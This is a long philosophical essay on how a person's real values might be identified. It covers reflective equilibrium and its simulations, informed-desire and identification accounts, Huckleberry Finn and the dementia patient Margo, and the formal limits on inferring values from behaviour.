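This is partly because the pool is small. If it also contained her views about caring for her mother and lending her brother money, limited family could support several convictions at once, and the gain in account and faithfulness could justify a second principle. But some things people value may have little connection with anything else they believe. A person who gives one of them up only to simplify her theory could reasonably doubt that she now has a better account of her values.

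The model also treats every commitment as equally firm, although Ana may be much surer about refusal than about family. It measures simplicity by counting principles, regardless of how complicated each one is. It represents only narrow equilibrium, though one could include background theories by adding their implications to the logical relations. Beisbart and colleagues think that extensions could remove these simplifications, and they regard the model mainly as proof that the method can be stated consistently.

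### Whether different paths end in the same place

Beisbart and colleagues ran the procedure from 500 random sets of initial commitments, using a pool of seven sentences. In 95% of runs the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75% of these optima were full equilibria. When they instead varied the weights for four selected starting points, the figures were 88% and 65%. So the procedure usually found a best position for a given starting point, but these results don't show whether different starting points led to the same position.

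Even a single starting point can have several best positions. In one example, the initial commitments were consistent and fitted two rival principles equally well. The computer picked one principle at random, and that pick determined which of two full equilibria it reached.

Later simulations applied the model to thousands of randomly generated pools. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, 77% led to exactly one. When two different starting points in the same pool each led to exactly one full equilibrium, they led to the same one in only 27% of 2,444 pairs.

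Since these commitments were random, the figures don't measure how often two friends would agree. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, so they could draw no general conclusion about how well it performs.

A person who considers one case at a time may diverge from others for a different reason. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model (*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, 2023), a simulated person's intuition about a new case may conflict with her rule. She can then ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or change how far a case may differ from the rule's central example and still fall under it.

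Two people with the same rule and the same intuition can reach different conclusions. Suppose both accept a rule that permits a lie only if it differs from a central example in at most one of four features. In the central example, the lie protects a relative, prevents serious harm, deceives someone with no right to the truth and brings the liar no profit. They then consider a lie that protects a stranger and brings the liar a profit. It seems permissible to both of them, but their rule forbids it because it differs in two features.

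One person changes her central example to an unprofitable lie that protects a stranger. The other changes hers to a profitable lie that protects a relative. Both rules now permit the new case. But if someone later tells an unprofitable lie to a listener with no right to the truth, and it protects a stranger from only minor harm, the first person's rule permits the lie and the second person's forbids it.

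Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people. Groups whose members began with different rules and shared little else ended in nearly ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped, but members still tended to diverge when they had intuitions about many cases. They did well at reaching the same equilibrium only when they also shared things like the order of the cases, a ranking of the features and a way of handling conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are unlikely to share all this, and suspect that when communities do agree, it is partly because their members talk to each other.

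The simulated people could not talk, and they never reopened a case once they had classified it. This restriction guaranteed that each person reached an equilibrium, but it may have preserved early differences that real people would correct.

### Convictions that fit together and are wrong

People can make a set of prejudices coherent. Suppose a man thinks foreigners matter less than his compatriots, and all his principles and verdicts fit this belief. Richard Brandt (1979) argued that firmly believing something doesn't make it credible, so making such beliefs coherent may only produce a consistent fiction.

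Defenders reply that this is mainly an objection to narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, the man also has to consider arguments against his view and evidence about foreigners. If he thinks they matter less because they feel less pain, he will have to give up that reason. But if his prejudice doesn't depend on any factual claim, it could survive. Carl Knight compares such a person to a scientist who follows proper procedures but is so committed to creationism that he still reaches unreasonable conclusions. Both cases show that a method can't guarantee a good result for someone who refuses to reconsider a belief.

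Brandt's objection is stronger against the claim that equilibrium justifies the man's values than against the claim that they are his. If he has faced the arguments and still thinks foreigners matter less, that may well be his considered value. We could then reasonably predict that he will act on it, but we would have no reason to defer to it.

Peter Singer (2005) objects to relying on our reactions to particular cases. He suggests that we recoil from pushing someone off a footbridge because our ancestors could kill people in similar ways for a very long time, whereas nobody could divert a trolley until recently. This difference has no moral importance, so he thinks the reaction shouldn't count as evidence.

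A defender of reflective equilibrium can include Singer's explanation among the background theories. If Ana finds it convincing, she can discount her reaction to the footbridge case. Singer replies that a method that absorbs every objection this way is "close to vacuous". T.M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge but thinks the method still has some content, because it rules out deciding, before reflection begins, that one class of judgments is justified or that another doesn't count.

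Singer's explanation doesn't settle whether the reaction belongs to Ana's considered values. Evolution probably also helps to explain why she loves her brother, and learning this may not make her value him any less. A conviction survives if she still endorses it once she knows where it came from.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), argue that the judgments reflection starts from need more scrutiny. Rawls's conditions would admit the judgment that killing at random is morally required, as long as the person making it was informed, calm, disinterested and confident. A stricter condition would admit only judgments that the person is justified in holding. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this condition because they think people should decide what counts as justified during reflection, with all the relevant theories in view.

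Some mistaken convictions would meet even the stricter condition. Suppose every adult Ana had reason to trust taught her that an unmarried daughter must give up work to look after her mother. She could reasonably start from this belief, and her other convictions might come to fit it. Yuri Cath thinks people with very different starting points are not necessarily unreasonable if they reach equilibria that seem perverse to us. On this view, Ana's belief could be a reasonable, considered conviction and still be false. Coherence also doesn't show whether a value that others taught her so thoroughly is fully her own.

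### Having more than one equilibrium

Kelly and McGrath also raise the worry that a good method "should lead rational inquirers who impeccably follow that method to converge". If two people follow the method equally well and reach opposite conclusions, each may be justified only from their own starting point. Scanlon recommends that they find where they diverged, such as an initial judgment or a principle that only one of them considered, and ask who made the better decision there. If neither did, he thinks they should accept that both views are equally justified. That doesn't make every view equally justified, since many would fail the same examination.

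Ana need not worry about disagreeing with others if she only wants to know her own values. Having several equilibria herself matters more. In the example with a weight of 0.1 on faithfulness, strict truth scored 0.984. A fourth position, with family as her only principle, has the same score. In it, she would confirm the job, help with the next application and reject truth. Like strict truth, this position has one principle, fits her commitments perfectly and gives up two of her four initial convictions. No other position scores higher, so both are full equilibria, but they share no convictions and contradict each other about truth, family and refusal.

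The step-by-step procedure leads from her initial commitments only to strict truth. But the fourth position is just as good by the model's own measures, so the procedure's failure to reach it is no reason to think strict truth is closer to what she really values.

The same person may also reach different equilibria at different times. David Copp objects that a standard of justification isn't firm if it changes as people change their minds. Rawls accepted that a person might have more than one equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reaches. He set the question aside, saying that the method is "a kind of psychology" and doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. Defenders who believe in such truths can reply that reflection may better justify a belief without guaranteeing that it is true.

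This reply helps less if we want to identify Ana's considered values. If every equilibrium she could reach contained the belief that she should refuse, we could attribute that belief to her without knowing which path she would take. If only some equilibria contain it, the method may show her which combinations of convictions she could hold together, but not which combination is hers. She could adopt strict truthfulness and sincerely live by it, but reflection would not have ruled out the alternatives.

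## Full information and identification as tests of real values

For Ana, strict truthfulness and "family comes first" can be equally good results of reflective equilibrium. Philosophers have proposed other tests that might distinguish between them. Under a full-information test, her real values are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Under an identification test, they are the present attitudes she endorses.

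### What an informed self would want

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) describes a traveller named Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make it worse. Clear liquids would soon help, but he doesn't want them. His craving is a poor guide to what is good for him because it depends on his ignorance.

Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium can make prejudices coherent. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he instead called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they could affect the desire. Nobody tells her what she ought to want. Brandt summarized the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995).

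Suppose Ana avoids nursing because she spent one frightening hour in an emergency ward as a child. Brandt would call her aversion irrational if it would fade when she repeatedly reminded herself what most nursing is like. If it would persist however often she did this, he would call it rational despite its origin.

The result depends on which facts she considers. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only established facts, while Railton requires full information. Brandt's requirement is easier to meet, but a desire could then become irrational just because science had advanced. A smoker who considered everything known about cigarettes in 1920 might still have wanted them, but might not have if he had considered what was known in 1970. Gwern's survey of this debate, *Against utilitarianism*, quotes Loeb's complaint that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of her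 day.

Railton also distinguished what a person's fully informed, rational self (A⁺) would want for herself from what she would want the actual person (A) to want. He identified A's good with the second, because A and A⁺ have different needs. A post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Her informed self already knows, so she doesn't want to look it up. Railton's own example is knowledge in general. A⁺ can't want more of it, because she already has it all, but she may well want A to want it.

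He therefore treats A⁺ as an adviser:

X is good for A if A⁺ would want A to seek X, were A⁺ in A's actual circumstances.

If Ana's informed self would make a superb nurse because she knows all of medicine, that is no reason for the actual Ana to become one. The adviser has to consider how much the actual Ana knows, how patient she is and how well she stays calm under pressure.

Railton thinks people already give some weight to what their informed selves would want for them. If Ana wonders whether nursing is really good for her, learning that her informed self would still want it for her should reassure her. If she learned the opposite, she might keep the desire, but she would probably feel she had a reason not to act on it.

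This defines what is good for a person, which can differ from what she values. Ana may value honesty even when a lie would leave her better off. To test her considered values, we would have to ask what her informed self would want her to care about, including things that do her no good. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, to allow for deliberate self-sacrifice, theories of well-being usually leave out some informed desires. A test of values would have to include those desires.

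### Whether anyone could compare every life

Connie Rosati has made two objections to "Ideal Advisor" accounts, a term from Rosati (1995). The first is that Ana might not care what her adviser wants. Norlin (1995) gives the example of a person who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser has to empathise with her friends to understand how this hurts them. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her would love it.

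Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, the adviser's empathy serves something she already cares about. This reply doesn't help if she has no such wish. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted.

Rosati's other objection is that no adviser could compare all the lives a person might lead. A life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness cultivate different sensibilities, whereas trying licorice ice cream leaves someone with the same tastes as trying peach would. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she might have no personality of her own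 with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

David Sobel had raised a similar problem in 1994, with the example of a first kiss. Someone who has experienced many kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody. He considered whether the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. The post by crazy88 sets out his doubts about the adviser:

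- Suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, so she may misjudge lives she once knew from the inside.
- The whole process might drive her mad.
- She might find ordinary life so limited compared with her own that she would think Ana better off dead.
- Her outlook would change over time, so Ana would have many advisers who might disagree.

Gwern answers that Sobel requires a judge of lives who never makes a mistake, which we don't normally demand of a method for making moral judgments. That is a good reply if the adviser only provides evidence about what is good for Ana. It works less well if the adviser's verdict is supposed to define what is good for her, because then there is no other standard by which the verdict could be slightly wrong.

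A more modest test might avoid these problems. Norlin suggests asking what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Ana doesn't need to compare every possible life to choose between nursing and the finance post. But if ten years of nursing would make her prefer nursing, and ten years in finance would make her prefer finance, then even under the modest test, two well-informed versions of Ana disagree. We would need a reason to trust one of them more, or to conclude that either job suits her.

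### Why correct a person's desires at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks the more basic question of why full-information theorists should correct a person's desires at all. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a good battery makes the watch track it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and we wouldn't have this reason to replace the battery. Full-information theorists usually hold that a person's desires make things good for her, so they seem to need a different reason to correct them.

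Defenders of full-information theories can't justify them just by saying that informed desires give more plausible answers. Enoch grants that they do, but he thinks a theory chosen only for its answers is ad hoc. If we already know which answers are right, it looks as if something other than the person's desires makes them right.

Sobel, who had criticised full-information accounts himself, defends them on this point. He says that a desire based on a misunderstanding is for the option as the person falsely imagines it, not as it is. Information gives the person what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of what each option would be like.

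He compares this with finding someone's favourite ice cream flavour. A careful tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time and varies the order, all without knowing which flavour she will prefer. The test can be right or wrong about how each flavour tastes to her, but her liking still determines which is her favourite.

Sobel's reply justifies giving Ana a more accurate picture of nursing. If she wants the job because she imagines a ward full of grateful patients, she wants something the job doesn't offer. The reply gives less support to other conditions philosophers have added, such as that the adviser should be calm or empathetic. Calmness may help her see the job accurately, but it may also change how she responds to what she sees. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in 2021 why people's responses when calm should count for more than their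 responses when emotional, and Sobel's reply doesn't answer that question.

Enoch defended his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already exempted theorists who propose to replace our ordinary idea of value rather than describe it. Railton may have another reply. He thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, not because the adviser wants him to drink them. Those facts also explain why the adviser would recommend the liquids. But Railton's explanation of why the facts matter still depends on what they would lead an informed Lonnie to want.

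The objection is also weaker if we only want to learn what Ana values. If she already has values, as the reporting picture holds, we have the same reason to inform her as to replace the battery. On the construction picture, though, she may have no settled value for the information to reveal, and the information may help to create one.

### When the order of learning matters

We could construct Ana's informed self by adding one fact at a time. Railton suggests something like this, because we often know how a small change in someone's beliefs would affect her desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. But Railton admits that this extends to full information only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he calls "a big 'if'".

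Carlsmith thinks the order in which someone takes in information may well affect what they end up valuing. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her as well. If becoming fully informed includes reading it, her informed self may be an egoist, though perhaps the novel would have no effect if she read certain other books first. She would now call the change brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. Finding out more about the novel can't settle which description is right, because she already knows what it would do to her.

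A person could choose a method of reflection by her present standards, but those standards may conflict, and she may doubt some of them. She could also ask which method her idealised self would choose, but she would first have to know which idealised self to ask. Even if a method produces people who approve of it, that doesn't justify the method, since successful brainwashing would do the same.

The same problem can arise without any manipulation. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, describes a child who thinks all violence is atrocious. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. Both views grow out of his early conviction, and which one he reaches may depend on what he happens to experience.

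Railton allows that an adviser may find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several options are equally good for the person. Disagreement between advisers is harder to deal with, because each may be sure the other has gone wrong. But they may still agree on some things. Carlsmith, for example, expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks. As with rival reflective equilibria, we could attribute to Ana whatever every route supports. Where the routes diverge, Carlsmith thinks a person has to decide what to care about rather than simply discover it.

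The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky faced this problem in 2004 when he proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. crazy88 quotes him as defining this in part as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would model how a person makes decisions, replace her false beliefs with true ones and work out what she would then choose. If she reached for a glass of bleach because she thought it was water, the AI would give her water. crazy88 argues that the method can tolerate some mistakes because it only has to discover people's values well enough, not define them. The post also suggests simulating versions of a person who had developed along different paths and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This would avoid most of Sobel's objections, but someone would have to decide which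 versions to include, and a different selection could produce a different result. Yudkowsky's definition gives priority to wishes that converge, so it offers less guidance where wishes diverge.

### What a person values and what she only wants

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) starts from desires that people disown. A mother whose baby won't stop screaming in the bath may feel a sudden urge to drown it, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. Watson says neither of them values these acts at all. The mother doesn't see drowning the baby as a small good outweighed by a greater evil, however strong her urge is.

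He distinguishes a person's *motivational system*, which consists of whatever moves her to act, from her *valuational system*, which consists of the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. The systems overlap, but when they conflict, a person can act intentionally and still fail to do what she values.

Harry Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to move her to act. Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If the squash player wants to hit his opponent and also wants not to act on that urge, we need a reason to count the second desire as what he really wants. Watson's reason is that the second desire reflects the player's judgment of what is worth doing.

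This test can give a different result from the full-information test. The squash player may know every relevant fact and still feel the urge, but he doesn't value acting on it. Lonnie may see nothing wrong with his craving for milk, so asking whether he endorses it won't reveal his mistake.

Suppose Ana tells the employer the truth while badly wanting to lie for her brother. If she calmly thinks that loyalty never justifies such a lie, her wish to lie is only a desire. But she may instead calmly think that loyalty and honesty both belong to a good life. Both are then her values under Watson's distinction, which doesn't rank them.

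Watson later decided that he had tied valuing too closely to judging something best. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he notes that someone may wholeheartedly do something because it is fun or thrilling, while thinking that another option would be better. Her desire to do it isn't alien to her, so she can identify with an act that her principles don't support.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

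In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a white boy who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the free states, Huck's conscience troubles him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaways stop Huck and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't, and says the man is white.

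Huck thinks he has been weak and done wrong. He doesn't conclude that slavery is wrong, but he realises he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest.

Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All the reasons Huck can state are reasons to report Jim, and he has only his feelings on the other side. Bennett thinks we should use our sympathies to check our principles and be ready to revise them, but he doesn't think feelings should always win, since sympathy can also mislead people. His contrasting case is Heinrich Himmler, who told SS officers that killing was their duty and urged them to overcome their natural reluctance to do it.

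Watson's original test seems to give the wrong result here. If we asked Huck in a cool moment what a decent person does, he would probably say that a decent person returns property to its owner. His loyalty to Jim would then be a mere desire, and his real values would be those of the slave owners. A defender could say that Huck is only repeating what adults taught him, and that with more thought he would include friendship in his idea of a good life. But then the test depends on what he would identify with after reflection instead of what he identifies with now, which again raises the question of which reflection counts.

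Nomy Arpaly instead argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck's reluctance is more than a blind feeling. He has spent weeks talking with Jim, sharing his hopes and fears, and has come to see him as a person much like himself. She thinks that when Huck can't betray Jim, he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is a good reason to protect him even though Huck couldn't state it. If he had kept quiet because the armed men frightened him, he would have done the same thing without this concern for Jim.

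If Arpaly is right, someone can care about what matters without holding a principle that it matters. Hauser and colleagues found that many people couldn't justify their verdicts about runaway trains, but that doesn't show that they had no reasons for them.

In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder propose looking at how well a motive fits with the rest of a person's beliefs and desires. The squash player's urge conflicts with nearly everything else he cares about, while Huck's concern for Jim fits with his other reactions to Jim during the journey. In Ana's case, we would look beyond what she says about her brother and ask whether loyalty also shapes how she spends her time, what she notices and what she regrets.

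But Huck's belief that Jim is property is well integrated too. He grew up with it, and it shapes his guilt and how he sees himself. By this standard, both that belief and his urge to protect Jim may be truly his. Readers who are sure that the real Huck is the one who protects Jim may be relying partly on their own belief that slavery is wrong.

### The side an observer approves of

Experiments suggest that observers do this quite generally. In the first of three studies in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people how far a character's behaviour reflected the character's true self, meaning who they were deep down. Participants were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad.

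The second study tested whether this depended on the observer's own values. It used behaviour that liberals and conservatives tend to judge differently, and each group was more inclined to see a person's true self in the behaviour it approved of.

The third study tested whether these results arose because people think the true self lies in feelings, or in considered beliefs, and the good behaviour happened to come from that source. It varied whether a character's beliefs or his feelings caused his behaviour. For example, a man may believe that homosexuality is wrong but feel attracted to men, or accept homosexuality in principle but react to it with disgust. Observers' tendency to find the true self on the side they thought good did not depend on whether that side was a belief or a feeling.

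Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found the same general belief in a good true self among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among misanthropes.

The studies measure what observers think, so they don't rule out that people have a true self or that it is good. But when a liberal and a conservative read the same description of a man and disagree about who he really is, at least one of them is probably adding something the description doesn't support.

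An observer can check for this by keeping the structure of a case and reversing its content. Suppose a boy has learned that slavery is wrong but, after weeks of friendship with a slave catcher, can't bring himself to warn the people his friend is hunting. If we call Huck's feeling for Jim his real value but this boy's feeling for his friend a weakness, we need to find a psychological difference between them. Arpaly can point to one, since Huck's feeling responds to a moral reason and it is much less clear that the other boy's does. But whether something is a moral reason is itself a moral question. Her account may therefore be better at explaining why Huck deserves praise than at showing which attitudes are most his own.

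When Ana approves of her loyalty and disowns her annoyance, her approval is part of what it means for her to identify with loyalty. A friend's agreement adds nothing to that identification. Her own approval is still fallible evidence of what she values, as Huck's case shows.

### Margo's instructions

These tests can conflict when someone has to decide for a patient who has changed. In 1991, the medical student Andrew Firlik described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She enjoyed reading mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump at random, and she painted and listened to music. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

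In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, while competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Should her doctors follow the document?

Dworkin thinks respecting her autonomy requires them to. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure of music, from *critical interests*, which concern what a person thinks makes her life as a whole good. Ana would now think that if she stopped caring whether she was close to her mother, she would have lost something important and not just a source of pleasure. In Dworkin's view, Margo can no longer form critical interests, because she has lost her sense of her life as a whole. Those she formed earlier still count, and so does her decision about how her life should end. He grants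 there may be other good reasons to treat her, but thinks treating her would violate her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser replies in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this gives the document too much authority. Many people don't plan their lives around a single idea of how the whole should go. Margo also had to guess what dementia would be like. Competent patients can change their minds when an illness turns out to be better than they feared, but Margo can no longer reconsider her document. Dresser thinks Margo's doctors should give real weight to the life she is now enjoying. Dresser also suggests that dementia might weaken the psychological links between the earlier and later Margo so much that the earlier one has no authority over the later one.

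Applying a full-information test means asking what the earlier Margo would have written if she had known how contented she would be. If she refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and in pain, she would probably have withdrawn the refusal. But if she refused because she didn't want her life to end in dependence and confusion, knowing this might have made no difference. Doctors can't tell which reason she had from the words "no treatment" alone, but if they know it was the second, they can't dismiss the document as a mistake about the facts.

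In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's claim that a patient needs a sense of her whole life to have critical interests. She thinks a person can value something without that sense. Someone who values an activity thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her sense of her own worth may depend on how well she lives up to it. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr. B, a patient with Alzheimer's who took part in a psychologist's research. He thought of it as serious scientific work and had little interest in the games at his day centre. He may have been unable to tell the story of his life, but he still distinguished activities worth doing from those that only passed the time.

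Jaworska holds that carers should respect the values such a patient has now and help with the planning he can no longer do. Her view resembles Watson's distinction between valuing and desiring, but she doesn't require the patient to describe a good life as a whole.

It is hard to tell from Firlik's description whether Margo still values anything in this sense. Her carers could look for signs, such as whether she takes pride in a painting, is ashamed of a careless one, or objects when someone else finishes one for her. If she only enjoys the colours, Jaworska's argument gives them no reason to set the document aside, and they would have to rely on Dresser's to do so. If painting still matters to her as research mattered to Dr. B, she has a present value that conflicts with her earlier instructions, and Jaworska would have her carers treat the pneumonia.

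## Inferring another person's values from words and choices

Margo's carers have to work out what she values by watching her. A daughter who guesses what her unconscious father would want and an economist who studies shopping records have similar tasks. All of them can observe only what a person does and says, so they need some view of how values lead to behaviour.

### One choice and two opposite sets of values

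Suppose an observer knows only that Ana told the employer the truth about her brother. The obvious explanation is that she values honesty above helping him and acted accordingly, but her act is also consistent with a second explanation, that she values helping him above honesty and reliably does the opposite of what she values. The second explanation is bizarre, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that her behaviour alone can't rule it out.

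They divide any explanation of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function* R gives each possible act a number, which is higher the more the person values it. A *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits her behaviour π if p(R) = π. At least three explanations fit Ana's choice:

| Explanation | R(truth) | R(lie) | How she chooses | What she does |
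|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and rational | 1 | −1 | Picks the act with the higher number | Tells the truth |
| Loyal and perverse | −1 | 1 | Picks the act with the lower number | Tells the truth |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Tells the truth whatever the numbers are | Tells the truth |

The perverse explanation comes from the rational one by reversing both parts. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then:

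−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel, so this works for any explanation that fits the behaviour. In fact, any values can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the values and produces that behaviour.

Watching Ana for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because speaking is also behaviour. If Ana says "I value honesty", the perverse Ana, who always says the opposite of what would serve her values, would say it too.

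Someone who acts on Ana's behalf may serve the wrong values, and the paper uses a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much could be lost. Without some assumption about how rational Ana is, any action the helper takes could be one that, by her actual values, loses at least half as much as the worst possible loss.

### Why the simpler explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, and a perverse Ana seems more complicated than an honest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity* K. To turn a program for the honest Ana into one for the perverse Ana, a programmer needs to add only a short instruction that reverses both signs:

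K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The constant *c* is the length of that instruction, which stays the same however complicated Ana is. If a full account of her filled a thousand pages, the opposite account would be about a line longer.

The explanations that simplicity does favour are useless. One is that Ana always wants to do exactly what she is doing. To state it, we need only describe her behaviour and add that she wanted it. Any rival explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. For the same reason, no rival can be much shorter than the explanation that Ana is indifferent to everything.

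The account of a person's values that we would accept has to contain more information, including which of her acts were mistakes and how serious they were. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of these shoppers' values would have to include how far the irrelevant digits distorted each price, but that isn't needed if we assume they wanted to pay exactly what they offered.

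Armstrong and Mindermann prove only part of this. Their results about the perverse and the useless explanations hold for any reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right account of Ana has the shortest program, but they would have to know that account first. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the account we would accept is more complex than the useless ones, on the grounds that it would have to describe many biases and that people disagree about what is rational.

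### Assumptions that break the tie

People infer each other's values every day and often agree, so they must share more than a preference for simple explanations. They also share assumptions about which values people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

In one example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house with three kings, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. He has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. If she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win big, she has judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call is rational under either explanation, but the two explanations attribute opposite values to her.

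We could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If he has the tens and she folds, we would conclude that she wants money. But this assumes that people do what serves their values when the facts are plain and the choice is easy, and Alice would also fold if she wanted Bob to win.

We could also examine how she decides. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she seems to want money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50%, she seems to want him to win. To infer either, we have to assume we have correctly identified which step is the estimate of her chances, which would be hard to do in a brain.

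Computer programs that infer values from behaviour often assume *noisy rationality*, which means that people usually choose what they value more but sometimes slip:

P(act) ∝ exp(β · R(act)), with β > 0

The higher β is, the more reliably the person acts on her values. If Ana tells the truth in nine out of ten similar situations, then β times the difference in value between telling the truth and lying is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Since we assume β is positive, she must value telling the truth more. That assumption rules out the perverse Ana, who would need a negative β.

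Noisy rationality fails when people keep making the same mistake. If Ana panics on the phone and says whatever will end the call, and so lies nine times out of ten, the program will infer that she values lying. Programmers can add specific biases to the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, but they have to decide which of her habits are biases.

Observers may interpret a person's behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The experiments on the true self showed that observers also tend to credit a person's true self with whatever they themselves approve of.

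Almost everyone would agree that people act on their values more often than against them, which is enough to rule out an Ana who always acts against hers. Agreeing on which of her ordinary choices were mistakes is much harder. Abstract values are also only loosely connected to behaviour. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that different values can lead to the same act, and that one value can support opposite acts. Concern for the community might lead one person to defend a factory because it provides jobs and another to oppose it because it pollutes.

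### Ranking only what a person never reverses

Some economists avoid dividing behaviour into values and mistakes. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious rule for deciding what makes a person better off. Roughly, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim describes this as defining welfare directly by choice, without reference to well-being or underlying objectives. The perverse Ana is therefore not a problem for the rule, which doesn't depend on why she chose as she did.

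Suppose the hospital canteen offers fruit, cake and a stale sandwich, and Ana's choice depends on which comes first on the counter:

| First on the counter | Ana takes |
|---|---|
| Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake | Cake |
| Sandwich | Fruit |

Suppose also that she never takes the sandwich when it is offered with only one of the others. Then fruit and cake both rank above the sandwich. But she sometimes takes cake when she could have fruit and sometimes the reverse, so neither ranks above the other. The manager can conclude that replacing the fruit with more stale sandwiches would make Ana worse off, but can't use the rule to decide whether to put fruit or cake first. Ana may still be able to compare the two, but an observer can't tell from these choices how she would rank them.

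A ranking built this way can't go in a circle. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, and the person had to choose from all three. The ranking would rule out y because x is available, z because y is available, and x because z is available, so she would have nothing left to choose. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling what a person chooses.

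The rule is strict, however, because a single contrary choice removes a ranking. Suppose Ana picks up the wrong plate by accident at 1% of lunches and sometimes ends up with the sandwich. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 lunches is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An observer who watches Ana for long enough will probably have to stop ranking fruit above the sandwich. An observer who has seen only three lunches may find many rankings, but three lunches are weak evidence for "never". Since people's answers vary even on questions they care about, the strict rule could leave much of what Ana values unranked.

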